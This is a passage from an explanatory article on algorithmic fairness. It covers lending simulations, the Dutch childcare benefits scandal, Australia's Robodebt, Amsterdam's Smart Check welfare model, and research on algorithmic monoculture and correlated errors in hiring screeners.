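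The conclusions depend on the values of *k* and *c*, which are assumptions. Nobody measured how much a late payment lowers a Massachusetts borrower's later chance of repaying. The model also assumes that refused applicants stay where they are, which Williams and Kolter would dispute. It reconsiders every borrower in every round, although a homeowner does not have to reapply for the same mortgage.

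Welfare has only one dimension, since *q* stands for both a person's risk to the lender and their financial stability. These can differ. A family that spends its savings to avoid a late payment keeps a good record but becomes less secure.

In the model, borrowers and lenders also do not change their behavior. In practice, some borrowers might pay late more often if the penalty were smaller, and lenders might raise interest rates to cover the cost. A lower penalty for one racial group would face the same legal objection as a separate cut-off. The model is best read as an explanation of how a neutral rule can preserve or widen a gap, and why the consequences of a decision matter as much as the cut-off.

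### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly tested these ideas with more simulations, for reasons Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulating Eutopia*. Standard credit datasets record what happened under one lending rule, so they cannot show how people would have responded to another. To measure long-term harm in a live trial, a lender would have to use rules it expected to hurt people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the related problem that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

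Palit and colleagues built a simulator in which people who see their group refused gradually stop applying. A lender trained for equal opportunity soon met its target and then behaved like one trained only for profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to equalise wealth closed the gap and still made two thirds of the maximum profit. But borrowers in this simulator lose nothing when they default, so it leaves out the harm that Liu and colleagues had found in lending too much.

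A simpler simulation, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), is closer to the pessimistic view. A fairness-constrained model narrowed the approval gap, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved over repeated rounds.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reused the 2003 credit scores and found a more hopeful result. They varied the weight the lender gave to fairness instead of imposing full equality, and assumed that a refusal lowers a score by 50 points. With the original score changes of +75 and −150, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, while leaving the cut-off for white applicants unchanged, reduced the lender's losses in the next round and also reduced rejections. When the aim was to equalise rejection rates, the lender also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and its losses increased.

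The comparison covers only the round after the loans, so it omits the lender's losses on the extra loans at the start. Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which a lender's accuracy improved because its borrowers were doing worse. They assumed that repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's score and that defaulting lowered it by 150 points. When the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted, and the lender could correctly reject them the next time.

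All these results depend on how a loan or a refusal affects a person's later finances, which lenders' records could help measure. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a difference in their credit scores some years later would be evidence of the loan's effect. The comparison would provide little evidence about people far below the cut-off, to whom a strict parity rule might extend credit.

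## Welfare agencies and their fraud algorithms, 2013 to 2026

As in the lending simulations, what followed a decision mattered as much as the cut-off in real welfare cases. The Dutch tax office used a model that discriminated by nationality, then demanded ruinous repayments from families over small errors. Australia's government did similar damage with simple arithmetic. Amsterdam built a model, tested it for fairness, and dropped it after a trial.

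### How the Dutch tax office chose families

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study. The tax office pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, so it sometimes has to ask for money back. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because politicians wanted it to. Political pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

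In 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration began to use a "risk classification model" on applications for childcare benefit. According to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and day care, and scored it from 0 to 1. Each month the office sent the 100 highest-scoring applications to caseworkers, who could not see which indicators had raised a score.

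One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The head of the benefits office told the authority that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, but never enough on its own to make the score high. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. The authority concluded that the indicator was discriminatory and had no objective justification.

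The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's model did not use dual nationality and would have counted someone with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport as Dutch. But news reports often name dual nationality as a risk factor, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) does. The tax office did keep records of dual nationality that it did not need, and the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million over that data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

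Staff also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud themselves, which an audit of the model's scores would not have detected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the office investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality. Civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

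### From a flag to ruin

A high score could delay a family's payment while a caseworker asked for documents. If the documents were in order, the office paid the benefit and any arrears. The worst harm came when the caseworker found a fault. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the day care contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid.

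The benefit covered up to 96% of costs for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. If a low-income family's day care cost €15,000 a year, the office would pay €14,400 and the parents would owe €600. If the parents paid only €400, the benefit on the €14,800 actually spent would be €14,208, so they would have received €192 too much. The office would reclaim the full €14,400, 75 times the overpayment. A high-income family with the same bill and the same shortfall would repay about €5,000.

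The office then demanded the money at once. It normally allowed repayment in instalments, but not for people it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. It automatically put anyone a caseworker had labelled a fraudster in that category if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, without checking what they had intended. It used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for instalment plans faster.

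Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they had to prove their entitlement without knowing what was missing. The office also had a financial reason to continue, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Families went into debt, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages.

Appeals gave parents little protection, as the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld judgments against them. The chairman of the data protection authority called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Narayanan uses the scandal as an example of harm whose root cause is the lack of explanation and appeal.

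### Compensation and the courts in 2026

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised every victim at least €30,000. About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The compensation agency had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

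About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum payment and 40% received more, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Payments averaged about €40,400 and totalled just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. Nearly 14,000 parents objected after the agency rejected them, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced on berthub.eu.

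These figures are not a reliable count of the people harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments, and on internal emails and memos. The ministry did not expressly deny the report, but said nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the compensation.

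Parents whose losses exceed the standard payment can claim more. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some families also lost custody of their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government has not, for now, carried out a promised review of every case in which the authorities placed a victim's child in care.

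In November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, who had sued in their own right. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) contains questions from members of parliament to the government about the judgment. The court recognised a harm that no statistic about applicants could include, because the children had never applied for anything.

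### What equal flags would have changed

A hypothetical example can separate the model's bias from the repayment rule. It has two groups of equal size, one with Dutch nationality and one without. The model flags 150 low-income families, each of which has underpaid its own share by €200, as in the earlier example.

| Policy | Non-Dutch families flagged | Dutch families flagged | Total reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
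| Unequal flags, full repayment | 100 | 50 | €2,160,000 |
| Equal flags, full repayment | 75 | 75 | €2,160,000 |
| Unequal flags, repayment of the excess only | 100 | 50 | €28,800 |

Flagging Dutch and non-Dutch families equally would spare 25 non-Dutch families, but 25 Dutch families would take their place. Reclaiming only the overpayment would save all 150 families from ruin, but the model would still discriminate. Even if both groups were flagged equally, full repayment would cost poor families nearly three times as much as rich ones, and parents would still struggle to get an explanation or win an appeal.

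The model probably selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 applications from 2013 to 2018. That is far fewer than the 42,000 recognised victims, and fewer than the roughly 22,000 who would remain if NRC is right. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

Flagging Dutch and foreign families equally would still have ended a wrong, because treating people as more suspect for being foreign is discrimination even if the check finds nothing. Officials might also have softened the repayment rule sooner if it had hit more Dutch families, but nobody can now test this.

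### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple averaging rather than machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records yearly income. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, which was correct only for people who earned the same amount each fortnight that year.

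For example, suppose someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. Their yearly income of A$16,900 averages A$650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, then under averaging they appear to have been overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The agency would demand A$3,250, even though they owed nothing.

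Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for instance by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and had already agreed to refund it.

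In 2023 a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

Even if Robodebt had made false claims at the same rate against men and women, or against every ethnic group, the claims would still have been unlawful. But a technical test that compared a sample of the debts with payslips would have shown that the method did not work. Robodebt is therefore a reason to test for more than differences between groups, and to leave the burden of proof with the agency.

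### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid such scandals. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of it. They told its history in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports published the calculations in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

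In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. This can delay much-needed payments, and in more than half of cases the investigators find nothing wrong. The Smart Check algorithm was meant to take over the screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

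The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects the score. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudices that had influenced whom the city investigated and what the city counted as an error.

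The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age, but after six months the council withdrew. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

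### Before and after reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports and adds the ratio between the two groups.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
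| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

The city chose to equalise the third measure, the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people whose applications needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

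The measure can hide even larger differences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another have made no errors. If the model wrongly flags 100 people in each group, the false positive share is 10% in both, even though the model has flagged everyone in the first group who made no errors and only one in five of those in the second. The measure is practical, though, because auditors can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags.

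Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data needed investigation, a programmer could use these weights:

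| | Needed investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 |

Half of each group now appears to need investigation, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

Reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The difference between men and women remained. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

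Fairness measures do conflict, as they did with COMPAS, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. It was also not mathematically necessary for the city to make the model worse for parents. The city had corrected only for nationality and did not check how the model treated people with children.

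### The pilot

Amsterdam's reweighted Smart Check model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. The city piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023. It had listed Smart Check in a public register of algorithms and promised to assess after the pilot whether the system was better for residents.

Smart Check led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The first model had shown the opposite pattern in both cases.

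Part of the failure came from the training data. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and the city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, but only about one time in twenty if it wrongly flagged 20%.

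The project's staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether the testing worked

Defenders of fairness metrics can reasonably count Amsterdam as a success. The first test found the bias against migrants before it could affect anyone's application, and the pilot exposed new problems within three months. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot with such bias would have been "very difficult to justify". By contrast, the Dutch tax office kept nationality in its model for years and removed it only when it stopped being useful.

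The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion 20 months earlier without any data. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. That concern proved correct, but the council might have raised it about any model, including a fair one. The council also objected that scoring every applicant to catch a few was disproportionate, which would have applied even if the pilot had found no bias.

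Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, exposed. He thought it was illegitimate to use past behaviour to judge what people would do in future, an objection that testing for bias cannot resolve. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, similarly said that politicians still had to decide what kind of profiling they considered justified. The city had not told councillors about the pilot until the month it was due to start.

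Discrimination continued after the pilot ended, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Fairness testing had given the city grounds to change the human process as well, but by 2025 it had not done so. The city had promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

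The consequences of an investigation did not change either. A city spokesperson said that Amsterdam tries not to punish people for mistakes, but that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". Van der Vliet and other advocates wished the city had worked on problems welfare recipients face every day, including rising living costs and the duty to report every change in their circumstances.

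The dispute over profiling has since become national. In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended halting data-driven profiling in the fight against fraud and crime until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission complained that politicians debate individual scandals but seldom ask whether the government should profile people at all. It acknowledged that a halt would significantly affect government agencies.

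De Zwart asked why Amsterdam does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If that system made a mistake, someone might get a letter about a benefit they could not claim.

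## Many employers and one screening vendor, 2021 to 2026

A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, while a Dutch family in trouble with the tax office had no other tax office to turn to. Being able to apply elsewhere makes many hiring errors tolerable, but it only helps if the next employer makes different mistakes.

Suppose two employers each reject 40% of their applicants. If they decide independently, they both reject 16% of the people who apply to both (0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same model and the same cut-off, they reject the same 40%. Either way, each employer sees a 40% rejection rate in its own records.

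The shared model is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Critics worry most about systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to turns them down.

### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

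The main philosophical argument against monoculture comes from Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, first posted in February 2021. They call a decision arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Many rejected applicants feel wronged by such a decision, but Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness in itself generally does not wrong them. The objection assumes that an employer has a duty to do what is good for itself, and they see no reason to believe in such a duty. They make exceptions, for instance when an employer has promised to use certain criteria. Racial discrimination is wrong for a different reason, and would be wrong even if it served the employer's aims.

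Software can apply one arbitrary rule in thousands of places. Creel and Hellman describe a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE". The portable scanner in the ambulance stamped that word on its images, and people with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. A hiring model can learn a similar accidental pattern from its training data and then apply it at every firm that buys the model.

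A person who fits the accidental pattern can then lose access to most of the labour market, just as Jamila, in Creel and Hellman's lending example, could not borrow from any bank whose tool had learned from the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, because jobs and loans strongly affect what people can do with their lives. Employers have no justification for using an arbitrary rule, and although they have some for using a rule that helps them, Creel and Hellman think it may not be enough when the exclusion is nearly total. Passing a fairness metric does not show that the exclusion is justified either, since a model can have equal error rates for every group and still misjudge the same individuals each time.

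They propose breaking up the pattern instead of looking for each arbitrary rule. In their example, 1,000 people apply for jobs and ten are well qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. Both make one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, none of them shortlists Juan. If ten employers each choose between the two models at random, the chance that all ten miss Juan is about one in 1,000, and the chance is the same for Alice.

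### Errors that commercial systems share

Creel and Hellman explained why systemic rejection would be wrong, but had no data on how often it happens. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for shared errors in commercial systems outside hiring. These systems came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and recognised spoken commands, labelled emotions in faces or judged whether a text was positive. Three companies offered competing systems for each task, and the researchers had the systems' outputs on eleven test sets over three years.

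On one set of spoken digits, the three systems were wrong 22%, 26% and 47% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than independence would predict on all eleven test sets.

Improvements to individual systems did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that both competitors also got wrong, although these cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected.

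Human experts can share errors, just as software can. Toups and colleagues compared two programs and two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, some malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists did so more than the programs. Only the programs showed a racial pattern. The programs' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent errors on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points below it on the lightest.

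Systems fail together partly because some cases are hard for everyone. When both dermatologists had judged an image correctly, the programs failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. When both dermatologists were wrong, the programs also tended to fail together. But difficulty alone would have to be extreme to explain the commercial systems' results, with about a quarter of the cases roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

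### One vendor's records

Data on real job applicants had been much harder to get, because an employer does not know who else has rejected a candidate. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 3,372,132 people who made 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor was allowed to have confidential company information removed from the paper, but not to block the findings.

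Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random people in the vendor's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the vendor recommended those who scored above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average.

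Bommasani and colleagues count an applicant without a recommendation as rejected. This is reasonable, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. But some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, and the records do not show whom the employers hired.

### Adverse impact that pooling hides

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues objected that the rule exists to detect discrimination by a single employer in a particular job, and that combining results from 156 employers can hide such discrimination.

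A small invented example shows how. One vendor screens for two positions, each with 100 white and 100 Black applicants:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Position 2 | 50 | 60 | – |
| Both together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.91 |

The pooled figures pass, but Black applicants for position 1 gain nothing from the other employer's preferences.

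Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). These 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. If the vendor had recommended Black applicants for them as often as the most favoured racial group, another 11,513 applications would have passed the screening. The researchers also found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of testable positions, and the affected positions received 14.7% of Asian people's applications.

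When researchers test hundreds of positions, some would fail by chance, so the 82 include only those that still failed after a statistical correction. Without the correction, 136 failed. The share of applications is harder to interpret because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants. The 82 positions averaged about 490 Black applications each, compared with fewer than 170 for the other testable positions. Smaller positions may have had gaps that the test could not confirm. About 60% of applicants also did not give their race.

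The vendor had tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it, and the games do not ask about race. The results do not prove that any employer broke the law. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and an employer in the United States could defend a model by showing that it predicts job performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on performance.

### Rejected every time

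In the data, 84% of people applied for only one position through the vendor. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got none.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with a baseline of independent decisions. For people who apply to three firms, for example, the observed rate is how often all three reject the same person. The baseline is how often all three would reject if each assessed a different person, picked at random, and kept its usual rejection rate.

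The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants. If every position rejected that share independently, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected every time, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied for ten. The researchers instead calculated their baseline from each position's own rate, and the observed share of applicants rejected every time exceeded it for every number of applications.

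Some of the excess arose because the vendor reused models and game results. At least 42 models served positions at more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score twice while believing that two firms had assessed them separately, though this affected few people. More often the models differed but used the same game results, which the vendor kept using for 330 days. If someone played while ill, those results could have affected every application they made for most of a year.

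Bommasani and colleagues then had the vendor's models score 939 randomly chosen applicants for positions they had never sought. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But few people can apply for everything from warehouse work to investment banking, so the researchers next drew each person's applications only from positions that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually chosen. People then had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered for an interview.

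### What the excess over independence proves

Real employers could reject the same people without sharing any software, because they may all notice the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and each employer decides separately, rejecting 20% of the strong half and 60% of the weaker half. Each employer then rejects 40% of applicants overall.

| | Rejected by two employers | Rejected by ten employers |
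|---|---|---|
| All applicants alike | 16% | 0.01% |
| Half strong, half weak | 20% | 0.3% |

Ten rejections are nearly 30 times as common in the second row, even though no employers share a model. An excess over what independent decisions would produce therefore shows that outcomes are correlated, but not that monoculture caused the correlation or that the rejections were mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by applying their method to an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Over the whole experiment, the baseline's predictions differed from the real figures by no more than chance would produce. For example, it predicted that 4.9% of fictitious people with 11 applications would never get a callback, and the real figure was 6.2%. Bommasani and colleagues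 therefore suggest that the excess in the vendor's data may be distinctive to screening by one central provider.

The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Kline and his colleagues deliberately made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, apart from traits such as race, age and club membership, so even employers with identical standards would have had no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and the dermatologists' shared mistakes suggest that human experts' judgments of real cases can be highly correlated too.

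The records don't include the same applicants' results from other vendors or human recruiters, so researchers can't tell how much of the correlation comes from the vendor. They also don't show how well people with low scores do the job, which researchers would need to know to judge how much of the correlation is justified. The records cover only applications made through the vendor's system, and some of the 21 people may soon have found work elsewhere. Several of a person's ten positions could also have been at one employer.

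Creel and Hellman's argument applies whether or not the rejections are mistakes. If the models are accurate, employers have a reason for turning the same people away, and the question is whether that reason is good enough. If the models are no better than chance, the vendor's clients have no reason for rejecting people based on a computer game.

### Three candidates and two firms

The strongest reply to the critics comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who helped prove that fairness measures conflict. They accept that outcomes are correlated but deny that this leaves more people out of work, because the number of jobs does not depend on who uses which algorithm. If 100 people apply to two employers that each reject 40%, 60 people pass at least one screen when the employers share a model, and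 84 do when the models are independent. If the employers have 20 vacancies between them, they will hire 20 people in either case.

Hedden and Raghavan consider firms that hire entirely by algorithm. Each firm in turn hires the highest-ranked person still available. Even when all the firms share one ranking, another firm may still hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's runner-up is the next firm's top choice.

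Their smallest case has three candidates, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cal, and two firms with one job each. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms in advance, so every ranking is equally likely.

- With one shared ranking, Cal goes without a job only if he comes last. That happens in two of the six possible orders, a chance of one in three.
- With a separate ranking for each firm, there are 36 possible pairs. Cal misses the first job if that firm ranks Ana or Ben top, which has a chance of two in three. He then misses the second job if that firm prefers the other remaining candidate, which has a chance of one in two. The combined chance is again one in three, or 12 pairs of the 36.

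By the same reasoning, if nothing is known about the algorithms, each group has the same risk of being left out whether firms share one algorithm or use ninety different ones. People often worry that one algorithm will put a whole group at the bottom, and it is more likely to do so than ninety different ones. But when firms rank people differently, someone can be left out without being at the bottom of any list. Cal could be second on both lists and still lose to Ana at one firm and Ben at the other.

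In practice, employers do not choose algorithms at random from every possible ranking. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, sharing one is sure to shut out a whole group, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, the mixture is riskier. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in a single shared algorithm.

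They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. They think this is unlikely, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. The pymetrics models are a partial counterexample. For up to 330 days after a person played the games, the models could not respond to anything the person had done since, and that is long enough for unemployment to become long-term. It is not known how often this happened.

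### Creel's contractualist argument

Creel has since developed the objection in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. The manuscript draws on contractualism, a moral theory that holds an arrangement wrong if somebody affected by it could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to other people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

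Hedden and Raghavan reject Creel's view that only applicants whose résumés reach a human being have had a chance at the job. They compare hiring to a sports league, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They also think Creel is counting the wrong thing, because getting past the software is worth little to a person who does not then get the job. In the example with 20 vacancies, 24 more applicants reach a recruiter under independent screening, but 80 applicants still do not get a job.

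They concede that those 24 people may gain something, such as interview practice or encouragement, and that human consideration might be valuable in itself. Whether this is enough depends on what contractualists should compare. If they compare totals, randomness only changes who is jobless, and it fails Creel's own condition. If they compare the worst individual prospects, randomness reduces something that matters even with the number of jobs fixed, because one person with almost no chance anywhere has a stronger complaint than many people whose chances fall slightly.

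The reply also depends on scarcity. A job that Juan does not get goes to someone else, and Hedden and Raghavan think loans and college places work roughly the same way. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later research because those fields are structured differently. When every program misses the same malignant lesion, no other patient benefits. Nor does anyone else benefit when a fraud model flags an honest family, so their argument does not defend agencies that might share such a model.

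### What separate algorithms can learn

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can waste information. In 2021, Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg showed that two firms can each be better off using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own, yet together hire worse people. This can happen because the second firm repeats any mistake in a shared ranking, whereas using its own ranking would add another opinion.

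A simulation by Hedden and Raghavan gave the same result. It gave firms imperfect estimates of the quality of 1,000 candidates. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy, but firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. Monoculture therefore need not be less accurate, but someone has to collect the separate estimates first, and if that means asking every hiring manager about every candidate, the algorithm saves no work.

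They think the objection about exploration is perhaps the most compelling. An employer learns how good people are by hiring them. If a shared algorithm underrates a certain kind of candidate, no firm hires any, and nobody discovers the mistake. If firms use different algorithms, one firm may take the risk. Employers competing for a fixed pool have to hire some lower-ranked people, so they learn a little even with a shared algorithm. In a further simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate algorithms still learned more than firms sharing an ordinary one. But firms that shared an algorithm built on all the initial information learned about as much as firms with separate algorithms, and hired better people.

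Both objections assume that separate algorithms make separate mistakes. The more their errors overlap, the less an employer gains by choosing a different one.

### Language models as screeners

Many employers now use large language models to read résumés, and these models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

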